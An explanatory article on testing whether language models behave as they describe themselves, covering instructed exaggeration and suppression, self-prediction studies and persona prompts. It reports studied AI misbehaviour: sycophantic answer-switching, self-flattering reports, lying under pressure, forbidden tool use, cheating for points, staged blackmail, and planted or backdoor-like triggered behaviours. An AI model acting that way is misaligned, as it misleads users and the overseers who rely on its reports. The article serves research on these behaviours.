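# Instructed-behaviour tests: checking whether language models behave as they describe themselves

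## What is an instructed-behaviour test, and why not just ask the model?

An instructed-behaviour test checks what a language model says about its own conduct. A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, and chat assistants built on these models readily describe themselves as cautious, wordy or inclined to agree with people. These self-descriptions can be free text, questionnaire answers or predicted rates ("I would do this about 30% of the time"). To test one, researchers tell the model to exaggerate the behaviour, suppress it, act it out, or follow its own description as an order. They then compare this instructed behaviour with the model's default behaviour, which is what it does under a neutral prompt that doesn't mention the behaviour.

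Suppose a user asks a model about its writing habits and it answers "I hedge a lot", meaning that it often qualifies claims with words such as "perhaps", "may" or "it seems". The answer may well be true, but the model may have given it for reasons unrelated to how often it hedges. Understanding how this can happen requires some knowledge of how developers build these systems.

Developers train language models in two phases. In pretraining, the network processes up to trillions of word-sized pieces of text, called tokens, and learns to predict the next one. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant. They usually begin with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of text, in this case example dialogues in which an assistant answers well. A common next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare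 pairs of answers, another network learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the model towards answers that this network scores highly. Šekrst (2026) points out in *Who Put the I in AI?* that nobody checks the model's internal states during post-training, so nothing in that phase ties what the model says about itself to the facts.

A model that says "I hedge a lot" may be repeating what people have often written about chatbots. The statement could also come from training in how to describe itself. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave models new personalities, had each model write about its own character in response to ten prompts (one asked for a long Wikipedia-style biography), and then trained it further on 10,000 of the resulting texts. This trained the model's self-description as well as its behaviour. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026)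 adds that the immediate prompt also affects the self-description, because post-training gives an assistant a role but no biography to draw on. "I hedge a lot" is evidence about the model's behaviour only if the model has some usable information about that behaviour.

Šekrst's counts show how much post-training can shape a model's self-descriptions. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, an older pretraining collection, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer one. In the example dialogues used to fine-tune a model called OLMo 2, it occurs between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion. The finished model's answers also depended on the wording of the question. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but in only 15 of 25 when the prompt demanded a single word, and it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it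 to ignore its guidelines. The models in this study had at most 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than commercial assistants, and what models say about consciousness is more tightly controlled than what they say about hedging. The results therefore show that post-training can have this effect, but should not be used to estimate its size in larger systems. Still, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) finds that larger models' descriptions of their ordinary conduct are also mostly generic.

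### What an instruction adds to simple observation

Researchers can easily count hedges instead of relying on the model's opinion. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), a study of AI systems that write reports together, uses a fixed list of 51 single words and 18 longer phrases and reports matches per 1,000 words. Researchers can then compare the count with what the model said. Blandfort and Pawar make this kind of comparison for other behaviours. They ask the model to predict its rate in each of many situations, measure the actual rates, and calculate how closely the two rise and fall together.

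Counting hedges isn't enough to check a model's claim that it hedges a lot, because "a lot" depends on the comparison. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), human persuaders used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than the language models did. A model could hedge more than other chatbots but less than most people, so "I hedge a lot" would be true by one standard and false by the other. Telling the same model to hedge more, and then less, gives a scale specific to that model.

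The instruction also checks whether the researchers' word list measures what the model means by "hedge". If a model told to hedge heavily writes text that any reader would call evasive, but the count of listed words does not change, the list is failing to detect hedging. A low count under the neutral prompt is then not good evidence against the model's self-description.

Researchers usually place the instruction in the system prompt, a block of text that comes before the conversation and sets the assistant's role and rules. A system prompt that gives the model a character to play or a named trait is called a persona prompt.

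### The four forms of the test

The table below applies each form to a model that has described itself as a heavy hedger.

| Form | Instruction | What a match looks like and suggests | What a mismatch looks like and suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerate | "Hedge as much as you can." | A small rise: default hedging was already near the top of the model's range. | A large rise: the model had been hedging far less than it can. |
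| Reverse or suppress | "Do not hedge." | A large fall: there was a lot of hedging to remove. | Hardly any fall: there was little to remove, or the instruction failed. |
| Enact on request | "Write in the manner most like you, cautious or blunt." | Cautious text: the model's choice agrees with its description. | Blunt text: the model describes one manner and performs another. |
| Follow your own description | The model's own paragraph about how it hedges | A count close to the default: the paragraph specifies the behaviour well enough to reproduce it. | A count far from the default: the paragraph overstates, understates or omits something. |

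None of these readings is safe on its own. For example, a small rise in hedging under the exaggeration instruction is equally consistent with a model that already hedges as much as it can and a model on which the instruction had no effect. The second explanation is plausible because in *The Personality Illusion* (2025), persona prompts for agreeableness and self-regulation clearly changed models' questionnaire answers but barely changed their behaviour in tasks. A test that also includes suppression can separate the two explanations, because a model whose hedging falls sharply on command does respond to instructions about hedging.

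For this reason, researchers often write instructions in pairs. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) includes a procedure that takes any named trait and generates one instruction to show it, another to show its opposite, and questions that never mention it. One instruction for impoliteness is "Do not soften your language or try to be polite."

Tests that instruct a model to suppress a behaviour can be hard to interpret. Post-training leaves models with a strong pull towards being articulate, knowledgeable and accommodating, and *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) describes how this pull resists system prompts that ask for something else. A model that keeps hedging after being told to stop may have an unusually deep habit, or it may be showing the standard assistant manner that most chat models share, in which case we would learn much less about that particular model.

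In enactment on request, unlike exaggeration, the prompt doesn't specify how strongly the model should show a trait, and it may let the model choose the trait. Maiya and colleagues used a system prompt that offered two traits from a list of about 150, which included "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without saying which it had chosen. Another model then inferred the choice from the reply. One version of the prompt asked for the trait that "feels most like you", another for the trait the model would most like to adopt, and a third for a random pick. Only the first bears directly on self-description, since even a person may want to have a trait they lack.

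Using a description as an instruction is called plug-in evaluation. The term comes from *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), in which researchers taught a model an invented word for a style of answering, asked the model what the word meant, and replaced the word in the prompt with the model's explanation. A good explanation should produce the same style. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) extends the idea to full self-descriptions. A model describes itself, and the researchers put the description in the system prompt of other models and of fresh copies of the original model. They then compare the resulting choices on 110 either-or questions with the original model's own.

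A fresh copy of the model that wrote the description resembles that model before it reads anything, so a close match means little unless researchers also measure a copy with no description in its prompt. Babu and colleagues include this control, which applies to every test of this form. They also don't treat a failed match as proof that a description is inaccurate, because "I hedge a lot" can be true and still leave out where, how and how much the model hedges.

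### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Over a few hundred answers, a model produces 4 hedges per 100 words by default. With an instruction to hedge heavily it produces 8, and with an instruction not to hedge it produces 0.5. The position of its default behaviour within the instructed range is

(default − suppressed) / (exaggerated − suppressed) = (4 − 0.5) / (8 − 0.5) = 3.5 / 7.5 ≈ 0.47.

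A value of 0 would mean that the model hedges no more by default than when the prompt forbids hedging, and a value of 1 would mean that it hedges as much as when the prompt demands it. Suppose the model rates itself 4 on a scale from 1 ("I hardly ever hedge") to 5 ("I hedge constantly"). Converted to the 0-to-1 scale, that rating is (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. The value for its actual behaviour is just under 0.5, so the model seems to overstate how much it hedges.

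The size of the overstatement depends on the top of the range, which in turn depends on how the instruction is worded. If a more forceful prompt ("qualify every single claim") pushed the count to 16, the position of the same default behaviour would be 3.5 / 15.5, or 0.23. The bottom matters less here because a count cannot go below zero, and replacing 0.5 with 0 only moves the original result from 0.47 to 0.50. A single comparison between a rating and a position is therefore fairly weak evidence. It is safer to keep the wording fixed across several behaviours or models and check whether higher self-ratings go with higher positions.

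Even if a model's self-ratings closely matched its behaviour, it might not have self-specific knowledge, meaning knowledge that fits this model better than it fits AI assistants in general. Researchers can check this with a generic-subject control, in which they ask the model the same question about AI assistants in general. If the model also gives them a 4, its self-rating contains no information specific to that model.

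Actual hedging rates can be much lower than these. The AI-written reports in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* averaged 3.3 hedges per 1,000 words from flat teams and 5.0 from hierarchical teams, around a tenth of the invented default. At such rates a short answer often contains no hedges, so researchers need a lot of text to measure a position within the range reliably.

### Having a trait, producing it and knowing about it

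The example separates three claims that discussions of self-knowledge often conflate. The first is that the model has the trait, meaning that it hedges when nobody mentions hedging. The evidence for this is the default count of 4. The second is that the model can produce the trait, which the count of 8 demonstrates. The third is that the model knows it has the trait, which requires a self-rating that is correct because of how this model behaves. A model that calls itself a hedger only because chatbots have that reputation would be right by luck.

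A model can show a trait when instructed to, even if it does not show that trait by default. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports on models that researchers fine-tuned to write insecure code while a system prompt described them as malicious and evil. The prompt was meant to stop the bad behaviour from appearing when the prompt was absent. Afterwards, the models very rarely behaved maliciously without a system prompt, but they did so readily when told "You are evil". Both results are accurate, but a tester who saw only the first would call the models safe, and one who saw only the second would call them malicious.

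A model can also have a trait and fail to report it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied planted behaviours, which researchers train into a model so that they know the true answer. One of their models replied entirely in French whenever a particular rare marker appeared in the prompt. When asked general questions about its behaviour, such a model tends to make stock claims ("I am helpful and harmless") without mentioning French.

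If a model hedges when told to, that directly shows only that it can hedge. Any further conclusion depends on comparing the instructed behaviour with the model's default behaviour and with its description of itself. The possibility that a result reflects only obedience is called the compliance confound.

### Judges, probes and steering

Word lists work well for measuring hedging but are of little use for traits such as arrogance or supportiveness. For those, researchers usually use a judge, a second language model that scores each reply against written criteria. Judges are cheap and fast, but they have biases. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had both people and judge models rate how far replies went beyond what the user had asked for. Across the 25 models, the judges' ratings closely followed word count, with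 a correlation of 0.87 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.44 for the human raters. This bias is a particular problem for tests of instructed behaviour, because telling a model to hedge heavily will probably also make its answers longer, and a judge might then give higher scores for the length. Counting hedges per 100 words is less prone to this error.

Other methods look inside the network. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers, known as activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept. They average the activations over texts that carry the concept, average them again over texts that do not, and subtract:

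direction = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it.

A probe measures how strongly a new activation points along such a direction. In the invented model, a probe could show whether hedging on command and hedging by default involve the same internal signal. Steering adds the direction to the activations, or subtracts it, while the model is writing. This is useful here because the prompt stays the same, so any change in behaviour occurs without an instruction for the model to obey.

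The difference between describing a behaviour and performing it also matters when researchers change a model's activations. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a small add-on that pushed a model's activations towards the direction for its planted behaviour, hoping the model would report that behaviour. The push alone could make the model perform it instead, for example by answering in French when it should have explained in English that it sometimes answers in French. To prevent this, they built a second direction from 168 pairs of replies, in which one reply mentioned an attribute and the other displayed it, and used it to keep the model describing the behaviour.

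### Other things that models describe about themselves

Habits such as hedging are only one subject of self-description. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, divide the field by what the model is describing:

- its behaviour, as in "I am helpful";
- its internal mechanisms, such as which inputs activate a given component;
- its uncertainty, such as an estimate that it gets about 70% of mathematics questions right;
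- its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as when a model states what a round of fine-tuning changed in it.

They also distinguish descriptions of a general property, such as "I hedge a lot", from counterfactual descriptions, which concern the difference between two similar cases, such as "I hedge about medicine but not about arithmetic". The second example is easier to test because it names the two conditions a researcher should compare.

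Different kinds of self-description need different checks. When a model estimates its uncertainty, researchers compare the estimate with the share of questions it answers correctly. When it describes its internal mechanisms, they alter its activations and see whether the output changes as the model predicted. Instructed-behaviour tests mainly check descriptions of behaviour, although tests of planted behaviours come close to checking descriptions of weights, because fine-tuning plants those behaviours by changing the weights.

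Pres and colleagues express all these checks as a consistency function, which in its simplest form returns 0 when a model's description of its behaviour matches what it does and −1 when it does not. Developers can raise the score by training the description to fit the behaviour or the behaviour to fit the description. Giving a model its own description as an instruction can also make the behaviour fit, within a single prompt. If it does, the two will match even if the description was originally wrong, so the accuracy of a self-description has to be judged against what the model does without instructions about that behaviour.

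## How well do models' self-descriptions match their uninstructed behaviour?

Researchers can ask a model how it behaves and compare the answer with its default behaviour, before instructing it to exaggerate or suppress anything. Any instructed-behaviour test has to improve on this comparison. Three studies from 2026 compared self-descriptions with behaviour for a range of risky behaviours, everyday chat and personal advice, and in all three the self-descriptions poorly predicted what the models did. Earlier work found that models can learn to predict their own behaviour, but it tested a narrower skill and the models needed special training.

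### Forecasting rates of behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar treated self-description as a forecasting problem. They divided each of nine evaluations (standardised tests of model behaviour) into conditions in which a behaviour might be more or less common. One evaluation measures sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees. The model answers a multiple-choice question, the user insists that another option is right, and the researchers record whether the model switches. Each academic subject is a condition, and the sycophancy rate for a subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons.

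Five of the other eight evaluations cover discrimination between applicants for things such as loans and jobs, factual knowledge, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, lying under pressure, and using forbidden tools. Two cover whether an airline's customer-service agent breaches policy and how often it passes a customer to a human. The last covers harmful acts, such as blackmail, by an agent in a staged conflict. The study had twelve entries from nine models, because it tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without a reasoning mode.

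For each condition, the researchers described the situation to the model and asked how many times out of 100 it would take the action. They then correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones, with 0 meaning no relationship. A model that gave the same number for every condition scored 0, because its answers did not indicate where the behaviour was more common. The average correlation across models and evaluations was 0.04.

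A short description leaves a lot open, so the researchers also varied how much information the models had and whom the question was about.

| Information available | Who answered, and about whom | Mean correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Short description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
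| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | A separate model, about this one | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The other models, each about itself (average) | +0.35 |
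| The other models' measured rates | Nobody: the researchers averaged the rates | +0.53 |

Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.24, so vague questions about its behaviour were part of the problem. The benefit came from seeing the test questions, because the smaller models predicted no better than before when the researchers explained in detail how they measured the behaviour but withheld the questions.

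In the generic-subject control, the model saw the same questions but predicted what "capable AI agents in general" would do. Its answers scored 0.28 for fit with its own behaviour. The 95% interval for the difference between the two versions ran from −0.10 to +0.03, so any advantage from asking about the model itself is probably very small.

The surrounding text still addressed the model as "you", so a model could have imagined its own response and reported that, whatever the final question asked. Blandfort and Pawar checked this with six smaller models by rewriting everything except the test questions in the third person. The correlations were 0.37 for questions about the model and 0.38 for questions about assistants in general, so this kind of self-simulation doesn't seem to explain the result.

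If models had private knowledge of their own tendencies, a model's predictions about itself should match its behaviour better than other models' predictions about themselves do. But the average of the other models' predictions correlated 0.35 with a given model's behaviour, compared with 0.24 for its own predictions. This comparison somewhat favours the group, because averaging cancels some individual errors. In a fairer comparison, which paired one model's answers with one model's behaviour, the answers correlated only slightly better with the answering model's own behaviour (0.27) than with that of other models (0.25).

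Models also showed no sign of private self-knowledge when given their own past record. A model given its measured rates in some conditions scored 0.19 when predicting the rest, while Claude Sonnet 4, an outside analyst given the same record, scored 0.28. Claude Sonnet 4 might be a better forecaster, so the researchers also had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six. On average, the models predicted no better from their own record than from another model's.

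### How much was there to know?

A low correlation could mean that the model's self-descriptions are inaccurate, or that the researchers measured its behaviour too imprecisely. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, has only 20 questions per subject. A model that would switch 30% of the time in the long run could easily switch on 4 or 8 of them instead of the expected 6, and then even a perfect forecast of the long-run rate would not match the measured rate.

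Blandfort and Pawar therefore calculated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect forecaster could expect. They simulated pairs of repeat measurements from the observed rates and sample sizes, and worked out how reliably such measurements agree. The ceiling is the square root of that reliability:

ceiling = √reliability.

For instance, a reliability of 0.81 gives a ceiling of 0.9. The researchers dropped any combination of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5, because noise would outweigh signal. Among the rest, predictions from the exact questions typically reached 27% of the ceiling and predictions from a short description reached 0%, a shortfall too large for noise to explain.

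There may also be little about a behaviour that is specific to one model. If all models find the same subjects hard, a model can predict its own errors from general knowledge, and a self-specific advantage has nowhere to appear. The researchers estimated how much room there was by comparing each model's rates with the average rates of the others:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the others' average, and c is the noise ceiling. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the share would be 1 − (0.6 / 0.9)², or about 0.56. Just over half of the reliably measurable variation would then belong to that model.

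The real shares ranged from about 0.04 for factual knowledge to about 0.97 for the airline agent's breaches of policy. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the absence of a self-specific advantage on factual knowledge. Models had much more to know about their own breaches of airline policy, yet they predicted them at only 0.01 from a description and 0.11 from the exact material. This result still needs some caution, because each model had only seven conditions in that evaluation and saw only the opening state of conversations that could run to dozens of steps. The share is also an upper limit on possible self-knowledge, because a model might have a stable tendency that it cannot report.

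Discrimination is a cleaner case because about three quarters of the reliable variation was specific to the model, and the models saw everything that defined each condition. Their predictions of their own behaviour scored 0.26, the same as their answers to the question about AI agents in general.

After the researchers statistically removed everything that the other models' behaviour could predict, self-predictions from the exact questions still correlated 0.12 with behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20), mostly because of the results on discrimination and sycophancy. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, but it could equally come from reading the questions well in ways that this group's average behaviour doesn't capture. The calculation cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

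Larger models were not clearly better at describing their own behaviour. On the four evaluations used for this comparison, self-reports from the three frontier models beat those from the smaller ones by 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is compatible with no improvement but also with a fairly useful one. Where frontier models did get better at predicting themselves, they improved about as much at predicting other models.

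### Flattering answers

Models described themselves more favourably than they described AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their predictions for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for agents in general. The gap was 9 points when models could see the exact questions. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, models rated themselves 7 points higher than agents in general when they had only a description. This pattern looks more like self-flattery than a general reluctance to name high numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it deserves less weight than the comparisons they had fixed in advance.

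The two questions also seem to prompt different kinds of answer. A model tends to state a policy ("I would not") and put the rate at exactly 0 when asked what it would do, but is more likely to estimate a frequency when asked what AI assistants do. In a check with the six smaller models, 72% of answers to the first question were exactly 0, compared with 49% when the researchers changed only the subject of the question.

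Flattery can make all the answers identical, which leaves no variation to correlate with behaviour. If it only lowered every answer by the same amount, it wouldn't affect the correlations. In the evaluation of forbidden tools, every model predicted that it would never use them in any condition, and the predictions were on average 42 percentage points below the measured rates. More explicit wording made this worse. In the evaluation of exam cheating, one Gemini model estimated its rate at 75%, but the estimate dropped to 0 when the researchers spelled out that the behaviour meant picking wrong answers for points.

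To test whether direct questions understated the models' self-knowledge, the researchers borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which respondents report how many items on a list apply to them without revealing which ones. The answers had an average correlation with behaviour of 0.00. Forced choices between two situations, in which a model had to pick the one where it was more likely to act, worked better. The overall correlation rose to 0.22, and the correlation for forbidden tools rose to 0.21. But a plain question about AI agents in general reached 0.26 for forbidden tools, so any extra information the forced choices drew out there seems to have been general knowledge about assistants.

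Language models answering personality questionnaires show what psychologists call social-desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Contreras summarises a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues, who found that models shifted their answers towards the desirable end of each trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more items. In a normal distribution, a shift of that size would move an average respondent to about the 88th percentile. The bias was larger in more capable models and seemed to depend on the models detecting that they were being assessed.

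### A questionnaire written for language models

Many studies of model personality, including *The Personality Illusion*, have used questionnaires designed for people. A mismatch between a model's answers and its behaviour is then hard to interpret, because human traits may not describe how models differ. To avoid this problem, Contreras wrote 300 new items about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models. A factor analysis, which groups items that tend to receive similar answers, produced five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

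To measure behaviour, Contreras collected five replies from each model to each of 20 ordinary user prompts, 2,500 replies in all. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 for the same five traits. Across the 25 models, self-descriptions correlated with human ratings as follows:

| Trait | Correlation between self-description and human ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | +0.40 | −0.18 to +0.70 |
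| Responsiveness | +0.18 | −0.21 to +0.46 |
| Boldness | +0.10 | −0.33 to +0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.54 to +0.23 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.49 to +0.16 |

The average correlation between self-description and behaviour was 0.09. Verbosity was the only trait with a reasonable match, and even that is uncertain because its interval includes zero. The trait covers more than length, with items on preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help. Self-described verbosity barely predicted the number of words in a model's replies (0.12), but was somewhat better at predicting how often the model offered to do something extra (0.35). Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 with reasonable certainty would take about 50 models.

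Bad measurement is less likely to explain the result for guardedness, because human raters gave their most consistent ratings on this trait. The models differed in ways that people could see, but their self-descriptions didn't match those differences. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it far above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the other models, but the raters placed it slightly above the middle.

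Models gave nearly the same questionnaire scores in different runs, and items within each trait agreed closely. This stability does not show that the scores reflect behaviour, because a learned way of presenting oneself would produce it too. The scores also depended heavily on the format. Contreras tested the same tendencies with agree-or-disagree statements and with short four-option scenarios, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −0.07). Part of the gap between self-description and behaviour may therefore come from the difference between answering a survey and chatting, but the study cannot show how large that part is.

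Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated 0.53 with ratings from language-model judges but only 0.18 with human ratings. Differences in reply length and formatting didn't explain the discrepancy. A researcher who relied on the model judges alone could reasonably have concluded that models describe their responsiveness quite well.

### Self-described traits and the advice models give

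Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, linked description and behaviour more closely. They rewrote statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as statements about giving advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that upset people should do so. They turned each statement into scenarios in which a user must choose between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 passed.

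The 25 models rated their agreement with the statements from 1 to 7, and separately advised users in the scenarios in their own words. A judge model decided which of the two actions each reply recommended, a simpler task than rating a trait. Its decisions matched the researchers' in all 100 cases they checked.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' behaviour with their self-descriptions only in scenarios on which fewer than 70% of human participants agreed. In one excluded scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human participants preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking at once. When one option is so clearly sensible, a model's choice may reflect how well it understands the situation more than any lasting disposition, so a mismatch with its self-description would prove little.

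All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the seven-point impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time on the remaining scenarios. This doesn't prove that the self-ratings were wrong, because the middle of the scale needn't correspond to a 50% rate of impulsive advice, and that rate depends on how tempting the researchers made the impulsive option. Comparing how the models rank avoids this problem, but even then, models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice.

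The study measures what models recommend to others, which may differ from how they would act as agents. Its prompts also told the models to commit to one course of action. That instruction doesn't mention any of the four traits, so the behaviour still counts as default in the sense used here, but it excludes the non-committal replies that models often give to dilemmas.

### When models can predict themselves

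The best evidence for self-specific knowledge comes from an experiment that trained models to predict their own answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict a property of the answer they would give to a prompt. A typical prompt asks for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and the model must predict the second character of its answer without writing the answer first. If it would have answered "Togo", the correct prediction is "o".

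Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new sets of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, and Llama 70B's rose from 26.4% to 48.5%.

Such a gain could come from learning patterns in the examples, which any capable model could do. To check, the researchers trained other models on the same number and mix of examples. GPT-4o, although more capable overall, predicted Llama 70B's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time, compared with 48.5% for Llama itself. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, with Llama correct 36.6% of the time. Giving the outside model more than 10,000 examples made little difference. GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the experiment, had an advantage of less than one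 percentage point in predicting itself.

In a further experiment, the researchers took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about the model's own behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

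Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behaviour by self-simulation, working out its answer internally and then reading off the property it was asked about. This would explain why the trained models failed on longer outputs, doing no better than simple guessing when asked for the main character of a story they would write or the length of their reply. In the conference version, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) state the claim more narrowly, using "introspection" only for access to facts about the model's own behaviour.

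These findings are compatible with the 2026 results. In the earlier experiment, models were asked about a short answer to one prompt, which they can work out on the spot, while in the later studies they were mostly asked about a tendency across many situations. Untrained models described themselves poorly in both, and the results on sycophancy also agree. After training, Llama 70B predicted whether it would give in to a doubting user with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was slightly more accurate, at 76.5%.

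Blandfort and Pawar repeated the 2024 training on four newer models to test whether learning to predict single replies also improves a model's descriptions of its general tendencies. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on properties of single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, roughly as the earlier work would predict, but the correlation between its self-reports and its measured rates of behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19.

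To explain this, Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a single reply takes shape in the network's activations while the model processes the prompt, so training only has to teach the model to read out information that is already there. On this account, a rate across hundreds of situations isn't present in any single pass through the network, because it is the combined result of all the model's responses. They suggest testing the hypothesis by using a probe to look for a model's own rates in its activations.

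### Training on rates also changes the behaviour

If practice with single replies doesn't help, developers might train a model on its actual rates of behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with a tendency to say "yes". They measured how much more often a model affirmed a behaviour when the affirming answer was "yes" than when it was "no". They fine-tuned four models on each model's own rate of answering "yes", which improved predictions on kinds of question left out of the training. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between predicted and actual tendency rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

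The same training also changed the tendency that the model was learning to predict, by 0.27 for Llama and 0.05 for Gemma 4 31B. The training examples came from the model before fine-tuning, so a model that learned them perfectly could accurately describe how it used to behave rather than how it behaves now. Researchers have to measure the behaviour again after training, and a second round of training on the new rates could change it again.

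A model's self-predictions can also improve after training because its behaviour has become easier to predict. In the discrimination evaluation, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. The correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's, which involves no self-knowledge, also rose by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma. The same calculation for Llama leaves 0.09. None of the four models improved consistently across the other evaluations, so what they had learned about themselves was narrow.

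Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to behave in particular ways could accurately describe some of those behaviours, without being trained to describe themselves. For the ordinary habits of an assistant without such fine-tuning, though, the 2026 studies suggest that asking a model about AI assistants in general is usually at least as informative as asking it about itself, and produces less flattering answers.

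## What happens when a model is told to exaggerate or reverse a behaviour?

Self-descriptions are a poor guide to default behaviour, so researchers have also tried changing the behaviour on purpose. The most direct way is to tell the model in the prompt to have a particular trait. *The Personality Illusion* did this with 12 models and changed their questionnaire answers much more than their behaviour.

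### Changing the description without changing the conduct

The models ranged from a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one experiment the prompt gave each model an agreeable persona, and in another a persona with strong self-regulation, which means controlling one's impulses and keeping to one's goals. The researchers built the personas from keywords for each trait and tried three styles of prompt from earlier work. They then gave the models two questionnaires, one on self-regulation and one on the Big Five, the personality traits psychologists use most (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

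The researchers also gave the models a task for each persona. The agreeable models faced moral dilemmas with no objectively correct answer. Each model first answered alone, then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched sides. The self-regulated models played the Columbia Card Task, in which a player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad cards lose them. Agreeable people tend to give in to others, and self-regulated people tend to take fewer risks.

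If a persona changes a measurement, the measurement should reveal whether the persona was in the prompt. The researchers tested this with logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + βx,

where p is the probability that the persona was present and x is the model's score in standard deviations. When x rises by one standard deviation, the odds that the persona was present change by a factor of e^β. A β of 0 means that the score reveals nothing about the persona.

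| Persona | Measurement | β across the three prompt styles | Change in odds per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-rated agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | × 37 to × 81 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 | × 0.95 to × 1.4 |
| Self-regulated | Self-rated self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | × 9 to × 18 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 | × 0.87 to × 1.2 |

The effect on risk-taking was never statistically significant. The effect on sycophancy was significant for only some prompt styles, so the agreeable persona did have some influence. The questionnaire and task results come from slightly different regressions, because the questionnaire analysis used all six trait scores at once. The exact ratio between the coefficients is therefore unreliable, but the difference in regressions is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

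The personas also changed self-ratings on traits they did not target. The self-regulation persona raised self-rated conscientiousness (β of 4.2 to 4.8) even more than self-rated self-regulation. It also lowered self-rated agreeableness and openness, although without a trait persona, models that scored higher on self-regulation had tended to score higher on both.

A researcher who checked these personas only with a questionnaire would have concluded that they worked very well. A model's description of itself while it follows an instruction therefore can't replace a measurement of what it does.

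There are two reasons not to read too much into the weak effects on behaviour. First, the link between each trait and its task comes from research on people. An agreeable adviser could politely keep its opinion, so a model that does this hasn't necessarily ignored its persona. Second, broad traits predict specific actions poorly even in people. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) that the correlation rarely exceeds about 0.20. With a correlation of 0.20, someone two standard deviations above average in agreeableness would be expected to score only 0.4 standard deviations above average on the behaviour.

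Trait prompts can affect performance on other tasks. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) compares models with and without a personality-shaping prompt and reports changes in capability and safety. A change in benchmark score is weaker evidence than a change in the behaviour named in the prompt, because altering a prompt in almost any way can affect performance.

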